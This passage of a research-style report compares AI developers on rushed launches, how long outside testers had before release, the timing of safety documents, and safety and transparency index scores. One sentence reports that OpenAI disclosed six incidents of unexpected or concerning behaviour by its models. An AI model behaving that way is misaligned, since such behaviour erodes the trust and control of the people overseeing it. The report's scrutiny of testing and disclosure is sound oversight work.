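All three launches by level firms were OpenAI's. Without OpenAI, the table would have one leader, no level firms and three trailing firms. The count therefore can't be used to separate the effect of close competition from OpenAI's own habits.

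### Late documents across the industry

Another way to compare firms, which doesn't depend on leaks, is to count the days between a model's release and the publication of its safety document. OpenAI took 87 days for GPT-4o and 23 for deep research, xAI took 42 for Grok 4, and Google took 22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the trailing firms were no slower than OpenAI in these four cases, but the cases drew attention because the documents were late, so the average is a poor guide to the usual delay.

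Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford University (2025), although it published a model card. British lawmakers questioned Google's delay in publishing documentation for Gemini 2.5.

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, did a much larger study of Chinese firms. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the 31 had results available at or before launch. For the other 22, about 70%, the developers published results after launch.

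SemiAnalysis looked for specific results on a named model, such as how often it refused harmful requests, and ignored general claims of safety training. It did not apply a main model's results to other versions or sizes, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). If a firm released one model in ten sizes and published results for one, the other nine would count as having none. The rule is reasonable, since sizes can behave differently, but it lowers the percentage of models counted as having results.

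Chinese developers have generally been behind the American leaders, so the study fits with trailing firms doing worse, but it has no comparable figure for American firms. China's binding rules also deal mainly with applications and their users, and don't require developers to publish tests of a model's dangerous abilities. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking the firms by these percentages or assuming that unpublished tests never took place.

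The timing of a model's safety documentation is not a reliable sign of how long the model was tested. OpenAI published o1-preview's system card on launch day, although METR had tested the model for only six days.

### How long outside testers had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that developers and testers had made public. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table shows the main figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

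| Model | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
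| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

Outside testers had a median of 11 days with the six OpenAI models in the table, if they had 15 days with o3. None of Anthropic's four testing periods was longer than eight days. On these figures, OpenAI, which had the most rushed launches, gave outside testers more time than Anthropic, which had none.

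Opus 4.6 is the hardest Anthropic launch to classify. The UK institute had less than half as long to test it as it had with Opus 4.5 ten weeks earlier. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. The shorter test suggests a rush, but the only sign that a rival caused it is that OpenAI launched a model the same day, so we leave Opus 4.6 out of the count. Including it would give trailing firms a fourth launch, or add one to the level firms' total if we compare Anthropic with the ordinary version of GPT-5.2.

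Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that more time allows testers to design new tests for a particular model, fix faulty ones and repeat them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such tests. Among recent models, GPT-5 seems to be the one testers had for the longest documented time. METR received it four weeks before release and spent three weeks on the evaluation. Some testers also had long access in 2024. Google gave them "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and miclchen infers from the dates that GPT-4o's red teamers had about two and a half months before launch.

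The periods in the table may understate what the firms allowed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, that its longest continuous outside test of GPT-5.5 took two to three weeks, which is longer than SecureBio's eight days. Google gave the same range for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic did not specify a period for its newest model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have allowed other testers more time, so the comparison with OpenAI is suggestive at best.

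We also can't use these figures to compare leading firms with trailing ones in general. The Chinese firm Z.ai told the institute it had commissioned no outside tests before release, and the institute found no public mention of any for DeepSeek, Alibaba or the French firm Mistral.

### Safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

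| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The three companies that lead in capability also have the three highest safety scores, averaging 2.3 compared with 0.75 for the other six. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that firms further behind do worse on safety.

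But the grades partly measure how much a company tells outsiders. The five companies that answered the survey all scored higher than the four that didn't. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company that does little safety work from one that says little about it. One indicator also records whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A company can test its models thoroughly and still oppose such a ban.

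The index also grades a company's general practice, not the haste of one launch. A firm with extensive procedures can skip one of them before a launch and still get a better grade than a firm that has no safety framework but delays a model for months.

A firm's ranking can also change without an obvious change in its position. Meta rose from sixth to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Neither was among the top two in capability at any of the dates compared earlier. Meta did better than OpenAI on one question about timing. Meta said that outside tests of its newest model had finished before the model was widely used inside the company, while OpenAI said that outside tests of its newest model had finished after wide internal use.

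### Transparency scores

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The researchers asked each company for a report and gathered the information themselves for six that did not supply one, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

IBM scored highest for transparency, with 95, although it doesn't build models near the frontier. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The researchers had also made several indicators stricter, which explains part of the fall.

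Of the six companies that have appeared in all three editions of the index, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. OpenAI was near the front in capability both times, so that does not explain its drop.

How much a company discloses seems to depend more on who its customers are than on its place in the race. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than those that serve consumers. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that the index measures disclosure, not the quality of a model. The index also doesn't measure how long anyone tested the model.

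The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades for information sharing put the companies in a different order. Anthropic has a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a B-, and no other company has more than a D+. These grades cover policies, promises and incident reports, whereas much of the Stanford index covers data and the use of models. Leading firms do better on the first set of questions but not consistently on the second.

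### If some rushes are harder to discover

The count of rushed launches depends heavily on what people have disclosed, so a firm that reveals more will look worse. Reporters know far more about OpenAI than about its rivals, and the company also reports some of its own failures. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, although no industry-wide standard required it to.

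A simple correction divides the number of known rushes by the chance that a rush becomes known:

estimated rushes = known rushes / chance of becoming known

Suppose the public finds out every time OpenAI rushes a launch, but only half the time when another firm does. The true count would then be four for OpenAI and eight, rather than four, for the other firms.

| Capability | Known rushes | Estimated rushes |
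|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2 | 3 |
| Level | 3 | 3 |
| Trailing | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 12 |

OpenAI's share would fall from a half to a third, and the share of trailing firms would rise from three eighths to a half. The view that trailing firms rush would look strongest, even though no new case had been found. If rushes at Google are as easy to discover as those at OpenAI, the correction applies only to Microsoft and Meta, and the estimate becomes three leaders, three level firms and four trailing firms.

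The correction can't change the count for a firm with no known cases, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Suppose a rushed launch has an 80% chance of becoming public at OpenAI and a 40% chance at Anthropic. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows how many rushed launches remain secret. If Anthropic had rushed two launches, there would be a 36% chance that neither had become public. The lack of known cases at Anthropic is therefore only weak evidence that it never rushed a launch.

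### The launches nobody counted

Even with a complete list of rushed launches, we would need the total number of launches that firms made in each position to tell whether firms in one position rush more often than others. Under the three-month rule, three of the eight clear cases came from level firms. If level firms made 60% of all launches and position made no difference, we would expect 4.8 of the eight to be theirs, so three would suggest that they rush less often than other firms. If they made only 20%, we would expect 1.6, and three would suggest that they rush more often.

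The closest thing to a full list of releases is the dataset behind GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which contains 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Seven of the eight clear cases of rushing came from these firms. If the dataset includes all seven, they make up just under 2% of its releases. That share can't be used as a rate of rushing, because the dataset begins more than four years before ChatGPT and nobody has checked most of the releases for signs of haste. The dataset also leaves out Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developers.

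GovAI built the dataset to study late releases in Europe, and it attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it found mainly to regulation. To study who rushes, a researcher would have to add each firm's position at the time and the length of its tests. Position could be estimated from ECI scores for many of the newer models, but test lengths are public for very few.
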